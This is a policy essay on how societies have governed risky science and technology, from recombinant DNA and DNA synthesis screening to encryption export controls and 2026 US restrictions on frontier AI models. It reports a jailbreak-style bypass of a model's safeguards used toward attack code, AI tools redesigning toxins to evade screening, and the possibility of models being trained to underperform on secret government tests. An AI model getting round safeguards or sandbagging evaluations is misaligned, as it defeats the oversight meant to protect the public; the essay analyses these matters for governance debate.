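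In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The microbiologist Robert Pollack phoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the worry spread in 1973, after a newly discovered enzyme had made it easy to join DNA from different species. Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it issued the first federal rules on this "recombinant" DNA, so he wasn't a neutral historian.

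In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The committee had no power to enforce this moratorium, which lasted about seven months. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines.

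The scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg drew up the final list of about 150 participants from 13 countries. Sixteen journalists attended after agreeing to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The participants knew a great deal about genes but less about epidemics. When a British specialist in intestinal infections asked the members of one panel which of them had handled germs that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. The meeting's most useful idea was biological containment, working with bacteria and viruses so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory.

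On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and told them that the public would insist on a say. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants approved it the next day with four or five votes against. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) is the final version. Under it, most work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, but nobody should yet clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

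The day after the meeting, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. Full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. A university that broke them could lose its grants, but a company using its own money could ignore them.

### The Cambridge review board

On the day NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing about Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA. After another hearing in July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4, the two highest levels of physical containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also created a board to examine the risk.

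In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choices for the board. He appointed eight residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and a doctor specialising in infectious diseases. He had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He had also rejected a panel of biologists, because scientists disagreed about the hazard and he thought it would be extremely hard to find knowledgeable ones who hadn't already made up their minds. The board could hire consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for reports. It had to answer the fairly narrow question of whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city.

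Cambridge Day reports that the board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would. None of its members had done biological research. In December they agreed that the work should go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions. The council voted nine to none in February 1977 to make their advice law.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to every laboratory in the city, whoever funded it. Laboratories had to train their staff, report any unusual staff illnesses and put a member of the community on their safety committees. P3 experiments had to use a weakened strain of bacteria. A new city committee could inspect laboratories, and violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. The most hazardous experiments, those needing P4, remained illegal.

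### Comparing the scientists with the citizens

Scientists on both sides thought the citizens had done well. In *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton quotes praise from George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and from his colleague Matthew Meselson, who supported it. Meselson's only reservation was that requiring the weakened strain made the P3 rules strict enough for P4.

The board couldn't have written the NIH guidelines, and it took the rule about weakened bacteria from a University of Michigan study. Its agreement with the scientists is weak evidence that the scientists were right, because both groups relied on much the same research. But the board showed that laypeople with enough time can understand a technical proposal and improve it. Its members met about 35 times, while the scientists at Asilomar had three and a half days. Researchers had little reason to suggest some of the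 board's additions, such as a community member on each safety committee.

Both groups were probably too cautious. By 1977 specialists had concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ, and NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978. Fredrickson mentions that none of the feared hazards had appeared by 1990. But the caution seems reasonable, because the delay was short and nobody in 1975 could have been sure that the hazards would not appear.

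Cambridge's process was much more legitimate than Asilomar's. Berg chose who came to Asilomar, and most of them wanted to do the experiments. Science for the People, a group of critical scientists, objected in an open letter that decisions of this kind needed public participation. The organisers handed out copies, but the meeting never formally discussed it. Such a closed process was acceptable while the scientists were only asking colleagues to hold back, but it became harder to defend once a federal committee had turned their statement into rules overnight. In Cambridge, an elected council held open hearings, set the question and made the final decision, and it could change the law later. In 1981 it replaced approval of each project with permits for laboratories, and Cambridge Day describes the later relationship as more collaborative. The city is now one of the world's main centres of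 biotechnology, so public oversight evidently didn't drive researchers away.

A city is still an odd body to make this decision, because an escaped germ could spread beyond its boundary. Both groups also had an easier problem than dispersed misuse. They were trying to prevent accidents by people who had careers to protect and didn't want to hurt anyone.

### A treaty without inspectors

Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar. At the end their spokesman said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. A month later the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. It bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

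The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and used the new genetic techniques. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, the biologist who had praised the Cambridge board, was among the Western experts who found this plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. He already had the necessary expertise in 1980, but he couldn't find the answer without visiting the city.

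Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet biological weapons programme. A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a government can destroy its stocks before a visit and regrow them afterwards. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheats.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows what a stronger treaty can do. It has three lists of toxic chemicals and their ingredients, with the tightest limits on those that have few peaceful uses. Companies that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts must declare them, and inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague visit the plants. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The treaty has sometimes failed. Syria used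 sarin after joining, and the nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018 wasn't yet on the lists. Chemical weapons are easier to control than biological ones mainly because an army needs tonnes of them, which takes large plants and a lot of ingredients, but a small group needs much less. In 1995, before the treaty was in force, a Japanese cult that had recruited trained chemists killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo underground.

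### When the attacker is an expert

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for years and had helped the FBI analyse the powder. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from a flask in his care but didn't prove the case. The FBI had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who was innocent and received a settlement of about $5.8 million.

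If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker was one of the specialists whom pathogen controls are meant to let through. Restricting anthrax to specialists keeps out novices, but specialists can misuse it without help. Suppose 10,000 people have access and each has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of mounting an attack. The chance of at least one attack is then about 10% a year, and cutting access to 1,000 people lowers it to about 1%. After the letters, the US government did nearly the opposite, paying for many new biodefence laboratories. Closer checks on staff could also help. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists later concluded that Ivins's mental health records should have kept him from getting a security clearance.

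### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had by then killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, unanimously recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

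In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and supported Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier had made clearer that his virus didn't kill the ferrets that caught it through the air. Supporters of publication said knowing the mutations would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. The government had also found no practical way to send the details only to people who needed them. One dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result. Both papers came out within three months.

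Experts should change their minds when they get new evidence, so the reversal isn't an embarrassment in itself. But this evidence was mostly about the benefits of publication and the lethality of one virus. It couldn't determine how much risk of a man-made pandemic is worth accepting for better disease monitoring, and a third of the board still disagreed on the harder of the two papers. The board also saw the papers far too late, when the viruses existed and a number of people already knew how to make them. Reviewers would have had better options than censorship if they had assessed the work before NIH paid for it.

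The US government has been trying to design such a review ever since. In testimony to the Senate, Parker (2024) said that Covid-19 had reignited the debate because the virus may have come from a laboratory research incident. Other scientists think the evidence points to an animal origin.

### American controls on pathogens and research

The United States now has separate controls on dangerous organisms, risky experiments and made-to-order DNA.

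| Control | Who decides | Who must comply | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed pathogens and toxins | Health and agriculture departments, under laws passed by Congress | Almost anyone who holds them | Organisms that aren't on the list |
| Risky research | White House sets the categories; a review board assesses projects | Recipients of federal research money | Privately funded work |
| DNA orders | White House sets the policy; a standards agency tests the screening | Recipients of federal life sciences money, and their suppliers | Privately funded buyers |

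The controls on listed pathogens have the strongest legal basis. Laboratories must register and accept inspections, and staff need background checks. Despite these rules, an Army laboratory shipped live anthrax, which it believed was dead, to almost 200 other laboratories over about a decade. A commercial laboratory in Maryland discovered the mistake in May 2015, when it found live spores in a sample.

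A new policy on risky research was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Officials took more than 14 months to issue the replacement, which came out in July 2026 and covers "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new properties such as easier spread. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy replaces rules based on a short list of pathogens with a test of what the research could lead to.

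虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) describes the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research. The government won't fund seven types of research, including work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system. It also won't fund the recreation of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu. A new independent board will review doubtful projects, a job the funding agencies used to do themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

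A list is clear but misses anything nobody thought to add. A test based on consequences covers new organisms, but researchers may not know in advance whether they will pass it. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, says the policy could prove too loose or too strict. 虎嗅网 also reports that about 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 will stay suspended. Roughly half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so suspending them looks like a poor use of the power if the aim is to prevent pandemics. Infectious disease specialists quoted by Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

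An independent board is an improvement, because an agency that funds research has an interest in approving it. But the president created these rules without a vote in Congress, and the next president could scrap them the same way. The rules also can't cover privately funded work unless Congress passes a law.

### Screening DNA orders

In 2002 scientists built a poliovirus from chemically made DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the measures that followed, beginning with software that DNA companies used voluntarily to check orders. In 2023, however, a team at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After a repair, the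 software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

A 2024 federal framework made screening a condition of research funding, but Trump's May 2025 order required officials to revise or replace it. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) and keep records for eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and send suppliers disguised orders. New machines that print DNA in the laboratory must block any job that approved software hasn't cleared.

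Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt, and dispersed misuse is most likely to come from people without a federal grant. Many suppliers may screen everybody anyway, since it is simpler than running two systems, but nothing requires them to. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other gaps. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, says that an attacker could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy doesn't cover DNA printers already in use. NIST may also lack the money to do its share of the work.

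Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers by 2030. If a fifth of suppliers didn't, an attacker who tried three at random would have a 49% chance of finding at least one of them, though any failed attempt might lead to a visit from the FBI. An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen could go straight to them, so Monrad and colleagues want policies that keep attackers from knowing. This is hard to combine with certification, because honest researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone else can then see which aren't. The conflict would disappear if every supplier screened.

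That would take a law, and Congress hadn't passed one by early December 2026. A Senate bill from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would require screening by all companies that sell to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A House bill from August is still in committee. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

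The industry is asking for regulation in this case. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter supporting a screening law. The signatories include leaders of DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Manufacturers that already screen want their rivals to bear the same cost, and the AI companies would gain a safeguard that restricts someone else's product. The public would gain too, so it would be a mistake to call this capture. The bill would also give experts only a limited mandate. NIST would test whether software can recognise a dangerous sequence, and Congress would decide who has to use it.

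## Export controls on encryption and on AI models

A law on DNA screening has to go through Congress in public. Officials can restrict exports faster, because Congress long ago gave them broad power to decide what may leave the country. The US government has twice used that power on software that millions of people wanted, restricting exports of encryption until 2000 and of two AI models in June 2026. Both times, it relied partly on evidence the public couldn't see.

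### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996 the US State Department classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to keep reading them. From 1992 companies could fairly easily export programs with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, about a trillion, and in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days by having idle computers try the possibilities. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long. Americans could use any encryption at home, but some companies sold the weak version everywhere to avoid making two.

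In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave anyone with a home computer encryption that governments probably couldn't break. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and in 1993 federal prosecutors began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason. By then people all over the world were using PGP, and MIT Press had printed its source code as a book, which anyone could legally post to Europe and scan. The State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook containing encryption code, but not a floppy disk with the same code.

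The Clinton administration proposed a compromise in April 1993. Manufacturers would build the Clipper chip, an NSA design, into telephones. The chip would encrypt calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of a key to it and would give both halves to police with legal authority for a wiretap. The encryption algorithm was secret, so officials let five outside cryptographers examine it to reassure the public. The cryptographers found no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut.

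In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, bypassed the system without attacking its encryption algorithm. Each message carried a field that identified the sender's chip and contained the message's key in a form that only the government could unlock. The receiving chip would decrypt a message only if this field had a valid checksum, a short number used to detect tampering. But the checksum was only 16 bits long, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze calculated that finding one would take about 42 minutes on average with the prototype he tested. The user could then send strongly encrypted messages that the police couldn't read.

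The NSA replied, reasonably, that nobody would wait 42 minutes to make a phone call. But the trick was more practical for email, and it suited people determined to avoid the police, the very people the scheme was meant to catch. The flaw was in parts of the system that the five reviewers' report didn't cover, and they hadn't been wrong about the algorithm. Hardly anyone outside government bought Clipper phones, and officials gave up on the chip within a few years.

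By law, judges couldn't review a decision to class something as a munition, so challengers argued that the rules violated free speech. Karn lost in a district court in 1996. The State Department had told Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written, and he sued too. In 1999 two of three appeal judges held in his case that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court then withdrew their opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government rewrote the rules before they did.

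In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over the controls, let companies sell most encryption products of any strength abroad after a single technical review. People could publish source code online if they notified the government. By then foreign firms were already selling strong encryption, and online shops needed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had built a machine in 1998 for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The controls had probably delayed the spread of strong encryption by some years, which had some value to the NSA. But they also did lasting damage, as researchers showed in 2015 when they found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the weak export versions.

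Society has coped with freely available encryption, though police now often encounter phones and messages they can't read. That is little evidence of whether it would cope with freely available AI that breaks into networks, because encryption mostly protects the people who use it and helps criminals mainly by hiding what they do by other means. The two cases are more alike in how officials made and defended their decisions.

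### Whether outsiders can judge

Officials who defended the encryption controls often said critics would agree if they knew what the government knew. Congress asked the National Research Council, part of the American national academies, to study the policy. Its committee of 16 included a former attorney general and a former deputy director of the NSA, and 13 members obtained security clearances and heard secret briefings. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the committee found that classified information often mattered to particular operations, but that people could debate the policy reasonably without it. It recommended relaxing the export controls gradually and opposed any limit on encryption inside the United States.

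The committee's rejection of the claim that only insiders can judge is strong evidence against it, because most of the members had seen the secrets. The public still had to take their word for it, but a committee with varied backgrounds is easier to trust than an agency defending its own policy.

The committee was judging a general policy, however, rather than the danger of a particular product. A single secret can settle whether a product is dangerous, for example if testers have found that a model can shut down a power grid. The 1996 finding therefore supports open debate about how dangerous a model must be before officials may block it, who should decide and how a company can appeal. It is weaker evidence that outsiders can judge every case, although Blaze showed that they can find flaws when they have the product to examine.

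### From company lists to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its hacking model Mythos only to partners it had chosen, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. The companies had the expertise to judge what their models could do, but a hospital they left out had nobody to appeal to. On 30 April the government told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations, according to press reports that AI Law Wiki (2026) summarises.

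On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered". Developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing. Like most executive orders, it creates no rights enforceable in court. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Trump had dropped an earlier plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies relative to China.

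The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking wouldn't be covered. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order provides no new money, and that collecting sensitive details about models in government systems gives attackers a new target.

### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone.

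According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past Fable's safeguards serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed controls only when the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, citing Axios, reports that another official instead made the familiar argument for giving defenders a head start, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

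The partner was Amazon. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later tried the task on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code Fable had produced.

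If that is right, uplift from the bypass was close to 1, and withdrawing Fable would have prevented almost none of the attacks that Amazon's report suggested. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Cyber Security News (2026) reports that more than 100 security researchers also objected to the ban because it was hindering defensive work.

The government had a better argument than the bypass itself. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, so a small flaw in the safeguards might be an early sign of a larger one. A company that loses revenue when it pauses a model shouldn't be the only judge of whether to pause it, and pausing a hosted model is easy to reverse. These reasons would justify a short suspension while federal experts ran tests. Transformer, which favours government oversight of dangerous models, objects that officials acted without a formal testing process or agreed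 threshold.

A ban on foreigners was also poorly suited to stopping hackers, many of whom are American. The R Street Institute points out that the directive didn't stop Americans from passing the model's answers to someone abroad. Transformer suspects that officials wanted the models offline for everybody and used export law because it was available. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two other explanations circulating at the time. Anthropic might have angered the White House by sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company, or the administration might have been continuing its quarrel with the company over military uses. Officials could have reduced this suspicion by publishing their reasons.

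### Whether an answer is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately, with no public notice or comment period. Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis novel and uncertain. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from everywhere. Export rules on technology apply when somebody "releases" it to a foreigner, and the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. A customer who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the weights. The government could reply that a rival who collects enough answers can train a copy, but the rules don't treat sharing an ordinary program as releasing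 its source code just because an expert could reconstruct the code with great effort.

Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible, since some of a model's answers might be controlled technology. But he noted that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. As in the encryption cases, challengers have limited options, because the 2018 export law exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review.

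### How access returned

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The letter, quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, exempted a list of named organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement. The list had more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026), *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

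The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a few customers, at the government's request. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear each customer first. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). No directive compelled OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In early July, officials cleared the model for wide release.

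The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique over 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to look for and report security risks, and to work with the government on releasing future models. Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports.

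The federal AI testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that account is fair, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when the Commerce Department acted. Political appointees had the final say, so this was not rule by experts, and better use of the available expertise might have led to a milder decision.

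### A framework nobody outside can read

In mid-July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, reported that the White House had taken over decisions about who gets early access to new models. A White House official replied that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. This reply is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement two weeks earlier. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, adds that companies needed government approval for their Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists, although the White House called participation voluntary.

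The administration finished the framework that the June order required by early August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials briefed representatives of more than ten companies on the framework and told them that the public wouldn't see it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes its contents, based on accounts from people who were briefed. A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but the framework defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review a company must store the model securely, limit which employees can use it and log everyone who does. Various officials carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

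The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly leaves them unrestricted after release. The government's effort to prevent dispersed misuse therefore covers only models that their makers can withdraw. Export law made a similar exception for published encryption code in 2000, also because officials can't recall something that has been copied around the world. But that is a reason to review open-weight models before release, when a warning could still help.

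Some of the secrecy may be justified. If officials published their hacking tests, developers could train models to do badly on them, and foreign states might learn which attacks worry the United States most. These reasons don't apply to the rules for becoming a trusted partner or disputing a decision. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes trusted-partner status as perhaps one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, though companies don't know how to get it. Secrecy may also weaken the review, because firms may not volunteer for it without seeing the framework, as Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports.

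The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could secretly name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other. The think tank, a firm opponent of Trump, presents this as a hypothetical. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But its example shows why published rules matter even to people who trust the current officials, since their successors will inherit the same powers.

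| Step | Who decided | Evidence and expertise | Reasons given | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption controls, to 1996 | State Department, with the NSA | Classified intelligence needs | General ones | No court review of what counted as a munition |
| Company lists, from April 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies' own tests | The companies' own statements | None |
| Directive of 12 June | Commerce Department | Amazon's report on a bypass | "National security", without details | Licence application, or a difficult lawsuit |
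| Partial release of 26 June | Commerce Department | A finding of "appropriate safeguards" | A short letter | No published route for those left off the list |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June to July | Government and OpenAI | Officials' preview of the model | Few | None published |
| August framework | NSA director on coverage, several officials on review | Classified tests | Unpublished | None that the June order makes enforceable |

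In late July or early August, five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and questioned the basis for the June controls, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition from the left and the right called for the framework to be published. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Lawfare listed open questions about it, including which models it covered.

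Otherwise the system has become calmer. Six companies signed a safety accord at the White House in late September, promising independent audits and internal controls, but the accord is only "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Anthropic has put a successor, Fable 5.2, on general sale. But the Commerce Department can still send another letter, and Congress hasn't passed any of the bills that would replace such letters with a published procedure.

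### Allies without a vote

The June directive made little distinction between allied users, such as a British hospital, and adversaries, such as a Russian intelligence service. Allied governments were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. A week before the directive, the president had insisted in a memorandum that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The government then made Anthropic do much the same to America's allies. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, concluded that a nation dependent on other people's technology "can be unplugged overnight".

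According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the European Commission had one of OpenAI's cyber models but was still negotiating for access to Mythos on 1 July. In August, nobody outside the administration could say whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner.

The June directive was less legitimate abroad than at home on any of the usual grounds. Unlike Americans, foreigners can't vote out the administration that issued it. The administration could at least have given them notice, a reason and someone to complain to, but it gave them none of these. No country has a right to another's best technology, and few people think the United States must sell its newest fighter jets to everyone, but cutting off something that foreign hospitals and governments have already built into their defences is different from refusing to sell it. It leaves them worse off than if they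 had never relied on it.

This also affects acceptance, which control depends on. Froman thinks other countries must now choose between American models they could lose at any time and somewhat weaker open-weight models, mostly Chinese. Each country that chooses the open-weight models moves its users beyond the reach of American controls and increases demand for models that nobody can withdraw.

To get permission to export its Notes software with longer encryption keys, the American company Lotus gave the NSA part of every foreign customer's key. Swedish officials and members of parliament used Notes, and many of them learned about the arrangement from a newspaper in 1997, although Lotus had announced it publicly in California. Foreign companies could then advertise that their encryption involved no such arrangement with the US government.

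### Weaknesses in encryption itself

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptography that the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they were there from the start. The companies said the flaws were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which US officials had chosen to withstand future quantum computers. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

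Blaze published his method in 1994, when little depended on Clipper. Banks, hospitals and governments depend on the encryption now in use and need time to replace it. Both companies are moving their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. Withholding the methods in the meantime seems right. It also fits the National Research Council's finding, because people don't need the classified details to understand the advice to switch as soon as possible. But the details would help a utility that can't replace everything at once decide which systems to replace first.

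The arrangement requires considerable trust in the NSA, which both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. As long as the weaknesses stay secret, an agency that knows them may be able to read messages that other people think are safe. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had put a back door into an official encryption standard, which gives some reason for suspicion. But on 2 December the agency publicly urged an immediate move to the newer standards, which it would be unlikely to do if it mainly wanted to exploit the old ones.

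The companies mention no date for publishing their methods and no outside body that will review the decision to withhold them. They agree with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies have already found weaknesses independently, so a third developer, possibly in a country with no reason to consult Washington, may well do the same before most hospitals and utilities have changed their systems.

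## What citizens can judge and what they accept

Hardly any of the people who rely on that encryption had a say in how long to keep its weaknesses secret. A supporter of expert rule might reply that ordinary people can't judge such questions, and that most would gladly leave them to experts. There is some evidence on both claims, though much of it concerns easier questions than this one.

### What happens when citizens deliberate about AI

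An ordinary poll often records opinions on a subject people have barely thought about. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample takes a survey, reads balanced briefing papers, discusses them in small groups, questions experts and then takes the survey again. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and writes recommendations.

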